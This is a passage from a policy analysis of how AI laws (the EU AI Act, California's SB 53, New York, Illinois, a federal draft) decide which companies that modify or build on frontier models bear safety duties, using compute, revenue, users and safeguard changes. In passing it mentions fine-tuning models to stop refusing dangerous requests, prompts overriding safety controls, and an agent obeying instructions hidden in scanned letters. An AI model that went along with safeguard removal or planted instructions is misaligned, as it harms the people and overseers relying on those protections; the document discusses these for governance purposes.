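Cursor's results support the idea that so much extra training changes what a model can do. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. The gain is less certain on a public test of software repairs in several programming languages. Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's software, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. None of these tests measured whether Composer 2 was more dangerous.

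Cursor then modified the same base more heavily for Composer 2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of the model's compute went into Cursor's additional training, which would put it at about 17 times the one-third line. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Once it offers that model, it will be an upstream developer, and covering it won't require a rule for modifiers.

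The case also shows that the rule is hard to apply without disclosure. Outsiders could not have compared Cursor's training with the original model's until Cursor named the base model, and even then the share of compute needed for the comparison came from a social media post. A regulator that wants to use a relative threshold would have to require modifiers to disclose the base model and how much compute they added to it.

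### Lower percentages

Several proposals would set the line below one third. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest 15% in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They were writing about a since-revoked US executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could have stopped training just below that amount, released nothing, and then done the rest as "fine-tuning". Counting all fine-tuning would have closed the loophole, but officials would have had to track a lot of trivial work. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore wanted to count fine-tuning only when there was enough of it to give the model new general abilities.

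They found their figure from data on how models improve with more training. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the data they used, random variation in the loss was about 1%, so they needed a fall of about 2% to be 95% confident of a real improvement. Loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of:

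0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. Several smaller rounds of fine-tuning would count together. Crossing the line would only add the fine-tuning to the total that the authority compares with 10²⁶, whereas in the EU it is enough by itself to make someone a provider.

Williams and colleagues give a lower figure, 10% of the original training compute. Under the same formula, 10% more compute lowers test loss by about 1.4%, 15% more by 2.1%, and one third more by 4.2%. By this measure, a 10% threshold would cover some modifiers whose improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. But the formula describes broad training, and fine-tuning aimed at one skill can improve that skill much more with much less compute.

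The choice between these percentages would matter mainly for companies that fall between them, about which there is little public information. Most fine-tuning uses so little compute that it would fall below all three, and Cursor would be above all three.

### California's count of later training

SB 53 sets no percentage threshold for companies that modify models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. So Birch cannot avoid the law by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adding another 2 × 10²⁵ later.

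Lightly fine-tuning a frontier model does not bring a company under SB 53. Suppose Birch trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and Cedar fine-tuned it for a day. Cedar's version is probably still a frontier model, since its total computing power is above the threshold. But the law's duties apply to frontier developers, and Cedar is one only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the same threshold. Cedar has used almost none.

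A lawyer could argue that the specification includes the original run, so Birch's compute counts toward Cedar's total. That reading would make the words about what the person "has used" almost redundant. It would also make every small company that fine-tunes such a model a frontier developer, contrary to the legislature's stated aim.

The same wording creates a gap for heavier modifiers. If Birch uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations and Cedar adds 2 × 10²⁵, the model passes 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much alone. On the reading that exempts the light fine-tuner, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model. The EU has a similar gap. If Birch uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cedar adds 2 × 10²⁴, the model passes 10²⁵, but Cedar has added only 22% of Birch's compute and does not become a provider under the one-third rule. The Commission could still treat Cedar as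 a provider if it found a significant change in systemic risk, because the share of compute is only an indicator.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had a separate rule for providers who heavily modified a model. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Because this compute threshold was fixed, it equaled 30% of the compute behind a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷.

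The table shows how much training a modifier could do before each rule applied, for a base model the size of Kimi K2.5 and for a larger one.

| Rule | Effect of crossing the line | Base of 5.9 × 10²⁴ | Base of 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, one third | Modifier becomes a provider | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | Fine-tuning counts towards 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
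| Williams and colleagues, 10% | Modifier could face duties | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Modified model is covered | Does not apply | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| SB 53, on the narrower reading | Modifier becomes a frontier developer | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Cursor's estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the first three thresholds in the Kimi column. But Composer 2's total compute is only about a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model would not have given Cursor any duties under SB 53 or the 15% proposal.

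### Risky changes that stay below the line

The more serious objection to these rules is that a change can be dangerous and cheap. Suppose Cedar fine-tunes Birch's model on eight Nvidia H100 chips for 24 hours. The Commission's method multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. With a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it used, the calculation is:

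8 × 86,400 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 0.0007% of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP behind Birch's model. Cedar would need nearly 49,000 times as much training compute to reach the one-third threshold. Yet a little fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and Toolformer's large gains took only about 0.1% of the original compute. Lowering the threshold to 10% would still exclude both kinds of change. A threshold low enough to include them would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

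A modifier could also split its work into rounds. If Cedar adds 20% of the original compute in spring and another 20% in autumn, the total is above one third, but neither round is. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether such rounds should be added together, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they should. Pistillo and Villalobos would count them together.

Splitting the work between independent companies is harder to deal with. Suppose each company in a chain adds just under a third of the compute already in the model it receives. After five companies, the total is about 4.2 times the original compute ((4/3)⁵), slightly more than Composer 2 has relative to Kimi K2.5, but none of the five has reached the one-third threshold. A rule could count all the training since the original release, but it would have to hold the last company responsible for training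 it did not do and might not know about.

Another route is distillation, in which a company uses a larger model's answers to train a smaller one. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the new model can be up to about ten times smaller than the original. A company that distils Birch's model has not modified it, so the one-third rule does not apply. If the new model is general-purpose, the company is its provider in the ordinary way, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train Birch's model towards the new model's total. The new model can therefore gain some of the capabilities of Birch's model while staying well below 10²⁵. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust for this saving when they compare such a model with a threshold.

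Dogwood would escape all these rules, because scaffolding uses no training compute. The rules also wouldn't count extra compute spent each time a model runs, for example by letting it try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of running compute can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and they suggest that thresholds should account for this. A regulator would find that difficult, since Dogwood's customers may decide how much compute to use on each task long after Dogwood has sold the product.

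### How fast a fixed line ages

Even for large training runs, the capability that developers can get from a fixed amount of compute soon changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers would need only about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations at the start, it would take about 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years.

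| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At this rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so by December 2026 a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model from that month with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, a tenfold fall would take about 25 months. These rates are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

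This problem already affects frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's definition of a frontier model would not include those models. A rule like SB 1047's, which covered modifiers only if the base model was above 10²⁶ operations, would not cover anyone who fine-tuned them.

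Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. This also matters for the one-third rule, because Cedar may have to estimate a closed model's training compute. If Cedar believed that Birch had used 10²⁶ operations when the true figure was 4 × 10²⁵, it would place the line at 3.3 × 10²⁵ instead of 1.3 × 10²⁵, and could pass the correct line without realising it.

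Meanwhile, more models may pass a fixed line because developers have more computing power. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If outside estimates are generally too high, as Kaplan found for Claude, the 2027 figure may be too high. Even so, a fixed line can miss efficient models at the frontier while covering a growing number that have fallen behind the frontier.

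A relative line should age better. If Birch and Cedar both benefit from better training methods, a third of Birch's compute may still represent a large change. The comparison is less useful when the base model is old. If methods for modifying models also improve sixfold in a year, a change to last year's model that once took a third of its compute would take only about 5.6%. The Commission's substitutes are fixed amounts, so they have the same problem as California's line.

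Both jurisdictions can update their figures. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold and revise its guidelines. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it cannot make the changes itself.

They would first have to decide whether the threshold should track a fixed level of capability or the most advanced models. Tracking a fixed level of capability would mean dividing the threshold by six every year, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training at 10²⁶ at around $100 million. At the same price per operation, training at the new threshold would cost about $460,000, which many small firms could afford. Moving the threshold with the most advanced models would keep the regulated group small, but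 it would release older models from the rules even if they could still help someone build a weapon. California has mostly chosen the second approach, since its review is meant to keep the definition at the frontier.

### The case for counting compute

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections and still argue that nothing else is as easy to measure. A company plans its computing power before a large training run, so it can know its duties in advance. It can calculate the total from its chips or from the size of the model and the data, and the Commission accepts an estimate within 30%. An authority can check the result against cloud bills. By contrast, nobody can know before training whether a model will become better at finding flaws in software, and tests afterwards may give conflicting results.

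A high threshold also exempts most small firms. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, a third of the compute used to train Birch's model would cost about $17 million. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly argue that only large organisations could afford to exceed their 15% threshold for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, since doing so would cost more than $15 million.

This defence is weaker for the EU's rule when the base model is small. A third of 10²³ FLOP would cost only about $33,000 at the same price, so a start-up or a university could become a provider by retraining a small general-purpose model. The mistake would be less serious because its duties would mostly be limited to documentation, but it would still have to complete them for a model that probably adds nothing to frontier risk.

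Compute is most useful for finding modifiers that have become much like upstream developers. Cursor chose the data, ran training across several regions, built its own tests and monitored the model for unwanted behaviour during training. A company that can do this can also test for dangerous capabilities, and Moonshot could not reasonably have tested a model that Cursor had not yet trained, so the one-third rule places the duty on the right company here. A regulator worried about Cedar's day of fine-tuning or Dogwood's tools would need a different criterion, and should not treat a low compute figure as evidence that either product is safe.

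## Selecting providers by company size and reach

A regulator could also look at the company instead of the model. Duties would begin once a company spent or earned more than a set amount (an entity threshold), or once its products had a set number of users. Nobody would then have to measure how much Cedar had changed Birch's model. California, New York and Illinois already use company revenue, though only for companies that have trained a very large model themselves. The EU counts users for some purposes.

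### A threshold of $1 billion in research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research would count only if its purpose was to develop or train advanced models on extensive and varied data. It would also need the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and can adapt or reason at least roughly as well as a typical person.

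The figure is illustrative. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or also require a company to pass a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a rule based on companies to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than the models. They count five to ten such companies in the United States, few enough for legislators without technical training to keep track of. Their example is o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and maths but would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in California's SB 1047. A rule based on companies would have covered OpenAI without anyone having to classify the model.

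Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶ operations. California's compute threshold misses those models. A spending threshold would cover Anthropic if its research budget was large enough, whatever the size of its latest model.

A company can also create risk without training anything. Poor security might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight and where many duties depend on the bank's size. By contrast, regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A law that covers the whole company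 also doesn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. The company could regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models.

A spending threshold still becomes partly outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year and the price of computing power stays the same, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years. The threshold would still cover the leading companies, but it would miss a firm that reached today's frontier at the lower cost.

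Spending is also hard to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that cost thresholds, like compute thresholds, lack a standard method for deciding which activities to include. The only openly available guidelines it found came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major technology companies. A company near the threshold could describe some of its research as product development, and an authority would need rules for checking this.

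Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their definition for companies like Birch, and it fits downstream providers poorly. Dogwood builds agents but does not develop or train a model, so on the most natural reading it could spend $2 billion a year on scaffolding and not be covered. That is odd, because Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that scaffolding adds to a system's abilities and risks. Cedar also seems to fall outside the definition, because its discharge letters are not an extensive and varied dataset. A modifier on Cursor's scale might qualify if it spent enough. To cover large product builders, lawmakers would have to add building agents to the list of research that counts.

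### California's $500 million revenue line

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer by training compute alone. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025), the committee's amendments that month added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gives no calculation for the new threshold, which looks more like the result of negotiation than an estimate of where risk begins.

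The enacted law has two tiers. A company qualifies as a frontier developer based on its training compute, regardless of revenue. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety plan, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

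The committee's analysis describes the fine of up to $1 million as a penalty for large frontier developers. A laboratory with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has to report a serious incident, but by this description it does not face the fine if it fails to.

Revenue can also lag well behind a company's abilities. Suppose a new laboratory earned $40 million last year, raised $3 billion from investors, and is spending $1.5 billion of that this year on training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California would treat the laboratory as a smaller developer until its revenue rose enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover the laboratory immediately because it plans to spend more than $1 billion. But companies already calculate revenue for their accounts, and an authority can check the figure without knowing anything about AI.

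Neither Cedar nor Dogwood would come under SB 53 by growing. Dogwood could earn $5 billion a year from its discharge agent and still have no duties, because it has not trained a frontier model. The revenue threshold only distinguishes among companies that already meet the compute threshold.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked the committee for a clause stating that a frontier developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. They said other companies routinely adapt models in ways that could increase risk. The definitions in the committee's analysis contain no such clause. The clause would have protected Birch, but unless lawmakers also gave duties to Cedar, nobody would have been responsible for the modified model before harm occurred.

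The yearly review of the definitions was also stronger in the July version of the bill, which would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Department of Technology, by contrast, can only advise the legislature. The department must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider the standards used elsewhere. According to the committee, the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as new figures for compute or revenue, so it could suggest a definition that includes some modifiers.

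*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. That choice could soon matter more. In November 2026, the governor proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns, set baseline safety standards, require outside oversight, and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If the legislature attached these powers to the existing definitions, the $500 million threshold would determine which companies are subject to them, as well as which have to publish a plan.

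### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The state then amended the act to follow California's law more closely. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful. Illinois's SB 315 also closely mirrors California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois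 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the three state laws, which all start from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Law | Revenue needed to count as a frontier developer | Revenue needed for the heavier duties | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
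|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | Over $500 million, with affiliates | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | None | Largely follows California | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois | None | Largely follows California | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Federal draft | Over $50 million | Largely follows the states | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day |

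Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, a requirement that California dropped from its bill. New York and Illinois require these companies to keep state agencies informed about who owns them. This should help an authority see which companies belong to the same group.

The federal draft differs most for small companies. A developer that trained a frontier model but earned $50 million or less would have no duties as a frontier developer. The draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the three frontier laws most. The laboratory with $40 million in revenue could then lose even its light duties in California. This could be a serious gap, because a company can attract enough investment to train a frontier model long before it has many customers.

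None of the four texts uses size to select companies that build on someone else's model. They show how lawmakers might exempt smaller developers from some duties, but a regulator would have to write a new definition to do the same for downstream providers.

### Selection by number of users

The EU's AI Act includes a measure of reach, meaning how widely people use a model. The Commission can decide that a general-purpose model has systemic risk even if its training compute is below the usual threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XIII to the act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, the cost of training, test results and the model's reach, as summarised in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). A model can qualify as having a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered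 business users. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no minimum. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the numerical thresholds have missed.

The EU's Digital Services Act classifies an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the systemic risks they create and pay for independent audits. The rationale is that a problem on a service of that size can affect society as a whole, even if the same problem on a small website would not.

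Reach matters for frontier risk because a weakness in a widely used agent gives an attacker many targets at once. But user counts can miss some of that reach. Suppose Dogwood sells its discharge agent to 500 hospitals, each with 300 doctors who use it and 20,000 discharges a year. The agent would have 150,000 users, but the hospitals would handle 10 million discharges a year.

| What the regulator counts | Dogwood's figure | Compared with the EU threshold |
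|---|---|---|
| Business users | 500 hospitals | 5% of 10,000 |
| End users | 150,000 doctors | 0.3% of 45 million |
| Patients affected each year | 10 million | No threshold |

Dogwood is far below both thresholds, even though someone who took control of its agent could disrupt 500 hospitals in one night. A recipe chatbot with 50 million users would pass the higher threshold while adding almost nothing to frontier risk. For agents, a better measure would be the number of important systems a product can operate, or the number of people who depend on those systems. Both are harder to count than accounts, and a company might not know either number.

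Users are also harder to count when one provider supplies another. If Birch sells access to Dogwood, which serves 500 hospitals, Birch gains one business user, but its model now runs in all 500. Birch will undercount its model's users unless its customers report their own customers to it. Counting is even harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can download and run them without an account with the developer, so a modified open model could have a million downloads and no registered users.

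The legal consequences also differ. Annex XIII applies to models, so a high count could give Birch more duties. Cedar could face the same test if it had changed its version enough to become the provider of a general-purpose model. Dogwood supplies a product, not a model, so the annex would give it no duties however many hospitals it signed up.

### Which EU authority supervises which product

Size and reach also affect who enforces the rules. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the sole supervisor of AI within very large platforms and search engines, and of any AI system built by the same provider or corporate group as the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities remain responsible for other companies' products.

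| Product | Who built the model | Supervisor of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's own office assistant | Birch | AI Office |
| An office assistant from Birch's subsidiary | Birch | AI Office |
| An AI feature within a platform with 60 million EU users | Birch | AI Office |
| An independent start-up's office assistant | Birch | National authority |
| Dogwood's discharge agent | Birch, with Cedar's changes | National authority |

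This division has practical advantages. The AI Office already supervises Birch's model, so it can examine the model and Birch's assistant together. Birch does not have to explain the same product to authorities in several countries, and it cannot change its supervisor by moving the assistant into a subsidiary. Very large platforms already deal with the Commission under the Digital Services Act.

When an independent company builds on another provider's model, the law has different regulators oversee the agent and the model. If Dogwood's agent starts obeying instructions in scanned letters, a national authority would examine the agent, while the AI Office has the powers over Birch's model. Each would need information from the other to find the cause. National authorities may also have fewer specialists in frontier models, and the start-up's assistant could be as capable as Birch's, since both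 run on the same model.

The Omnibus decides who checks that a company has met its duties, based mainly on ownership. It does not give independent builders lighter duties. A modifier's supervisor could also change as the company grows. If Cedar retrained Birch's model so heavily that Cedar became the provider of a new general-purpose model, and sold its own product built on that model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product.

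### What company size reveals about risk

Company size is a better guide to what a provider can afford than to the danger it creates. Before SB 53 passed, business groups critical of the bill argued that it should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and gave DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as an example of a small developer with a very capable model. They quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cautions against general thresholds based on developers' size because they may miss small companies with influential and potentially risky models. LawAI, a legal research group, likewise preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-based thresholds.

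The same report also warns that a threshold based on a company's total revenue could wrongly cover a huge business in another industry that is only trying out AI. Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue uses Birch's model, unchanged, in a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages. It has removed no safeguards and given the chatbot no tools. If the law covered every downstream provider with more than $500 million in revenue, the bank would have to assess its contribution to catastrophic risk and would probably find none. Counting only AI-related revenue or spending would avoid this but bring back the accounting problem.

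At the other extreme, two people could download a capable open-weight model, train it for a day to stop refusing dangerous requests, and publish it for free. They would have no revenue, almost no research budget and no registered users, so every threshold discussed so far in this section would exempt them, although their change may matter far more than the bank's.

Supporters can reply that many safety duties require money and skilled staff, so it makes sense to consider which companies have them. Suppose proper testing for dangerous capabilities costs $500,000. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 25% for one that earns $2 million. The smaller company might go out of business or do the tests badly. Authorities also have few experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want them to focus on the companies where their time matters most. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s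 Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition puts unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models.

This is a good argument for using size to decide how much a company must do once another test has shown that its product could be dangerous, but a weak one for using size to find dangerous products. California first selects upstream developers by compute, then requires more of the richer ones. A regulator could do something similar downstream by requiring any provider that removed safeguards to tell the authority, but requiring only those above a certain size to pay for a full set of tests. For smaller providers, the upstream developer or a public testing institute could run the tests.

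An exemption for small companies would need limits. Some precautions take little effort, such as keeping a record of the original model or not publishing a version that helps people make weapons. A small company can take these precautions as easily as a large one, so its size should not exempt it from them.

### Moving work between companies

A company could try to stay below an entity threshold by splitting itself up. Suppose a group spends $1.8 billion a year on covered research and divides that spending equally between two subsidiaries. Each spends $900 million, so neither reaches the $1 billion threshold.

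Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this problem before. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Banking regulators use common control tests to check whether the same owner controls several firms. Labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be obvious if a frontier company tried to split its budget, since only a few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

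This argument is convincing for companies like Birch, which journalists and investors watch closely. Among thousands of downstream providers, an authority would find it much harder to notice that two modest firms had the same owner. Ownership records like those in New York and Illinois would help, but those states require them only from companies that already count as large.

Lawmakers can avoid some of these disputes by defining a company's size to include its whole corporate group. SB 53 does this for revenue by combining the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, so a small laboratory in a rich group cannot escape the heavier duties by pointing to its own low sales.

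However, the law may let subsidiaries stay under the compute threshold by training a model in stages, as independent companies can. It refers to affiliates only in the definition of a large frontier developer, so a group could argue that neither of two subsidiaries had used enough computing power to be a frontier developer at all. A court might reject this as an obvious evasion, but a definition that also added up the whole group's compute would settle the matter.

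Birch could also pay an outside firm with a different owner to do risky fine-tuning. If the law attributes research spending to the company that does the work, Birch can reduce its total by using contractors. Attributing the spending to the company that pays for it would keep it in Birch's total.

### Dangerous developers behind the frontier

The hardest cases for an entity threshold are small companies whose models are no longer at the frontier but can still help someone cause great harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would not be enough if such models spread widely, and say they do not have "any very good answer". They still think the largest companies would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

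If only a manageable number of firms were developing a certain kind of dangerous system, lawmakers could write separate rules for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. If it grew, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks, partly by using frontier models for defence.

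The number of modifiers is already a problem, since anyone with modest computing power can change a capable open-weight model. A second entity threshold, for example at $10 million, would add many ordinary software companies but still exempt a pair of people who publish a model without safeguards.

Bennett explains that the July version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature if the office found that less well-funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The office would also have had to propose how to manage that risk, but it could not have added those developers to the law by itself. The committee's September summary no longer lists this duty. The Department of Technology could still raise the issue in its yearly review, but its task is to recommend updates to the law's definitions, and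 it would have to choose to look for dangerous companies outside them.

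## Selecting providers by altered safeguards, new capabilities or changed purpose

Two people could spend a day training an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and they would fall below every compute, revenue and user threshold described so far. A regulator could still select them based on what they changed. Williams and colleagues outline a procedure for doing this with models already under regulation, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for sensitive uses of AI.

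### Three questions about a modified model

The procedure asks three questions about anyone who has modified another company's model:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

The modifier has no duties if the answer to the first question is no. If it is yes, the modifier has duties when the answer to either of the other two questions is also yes.

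The first question limits the procedure to its purpose of stopping modifiers from undoing the rules on upstream developers. If Cedar retrains a small model that reads handwriting, the authority has no reason to act. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could, in theory, become dangerous if improved enough. Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, shows how that could happen. On the estimates given earlier, Kimi K2.5 took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Composer 2 took more than twice that. If a law covered only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the first question would have excluded Cursor, so the law would also need a rule about the modified model's total compute.

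The second question covers the two people with the open-weight model, however little compute they used, so the authority could act against them directly. It could also cover a company that never trains anything, because Williams and colleagues count changes outside the model as modifications, and people have used carefully written prompts to override the safety controls of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Williams and colleagues suggest one exemption, for models that their developers have shown could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

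They do not define "significant". An authority could define it by results, for example as a drop of more than five percentage points in the share of dangerous requests the model refuses on a standard test.

The third question is a backstop for changes that leave the safeguards alone. Williams and colleagues suggest three warning signs:

- The upstream developer has explicitly warned that the modification could create an unacceptable risk.
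- The modified model is significantly more capable than the original at tasks used in high-risk domains.
- The modification used a substantial amount of compute.

For the last sign, they suggest starting with a very high figure, such as 10% of the compute threshold that brings original models under the law. That would be 10²⁵ operations under California's threshold or 10²⁴ under the EU's. Cursor's estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ exceeds both. Cedar's day of fine-tuning used 3.4 × 10²⁰, about 1/3,000 of the lower figure, but either of the other signs could still give Cedar duties. They also give a separate figure, 10% of the original model's own compute, for how much fine-tuning upstream developers should allow without extra checks.

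A simpler rule would cover anyone who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Williams and colleagues point out that regulators may be unable to distinguish such data from ordinary biology data, and that the rule would miss every change made without fine-tuning.

### Registering and showing that the risk is acceptable

A modifier that the procedure selects must make the entry in the authority's register described earlier. It must also show either that its changes have not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has taken measures that reduce the risk enough.

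Suppose a security firm trains Birch's model to stop refusing requests for attack code, which the firm needs to test its clients' defences. The firm has knowingly altered a safeguard, so it must register. It probably cannot show that its version is as safe as the original, but it could run the model on offline machines, let only a dozen vetted employees use it, and record what they ask. Williams and colleagues give this kind of confinement as an example of an acceptable measure.

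The two people who publish their model could not do the same, because anyone who downloads it can run it anywhere. The procedure can therefore allow the security firm's change and forbid theirs, even if both trained their models in the same way.

Williams and colleagues prefer this design because it keeps upstream developers accountable for what others do to their models, lets the law cover few companies at first and expand later, and mixes specific and general criteria, which makes it relatively hard to game. They say it needs more research, partly because modifiers may not be able to measure their compute accurately. The amount of fine-tuning data might be a workable substitute.

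### The EU's rule on names, modifications and purposes

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk AI system on its provider, usually the company that first put it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
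- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A system's purpose can change without any technical change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the underlying model is unchanged.

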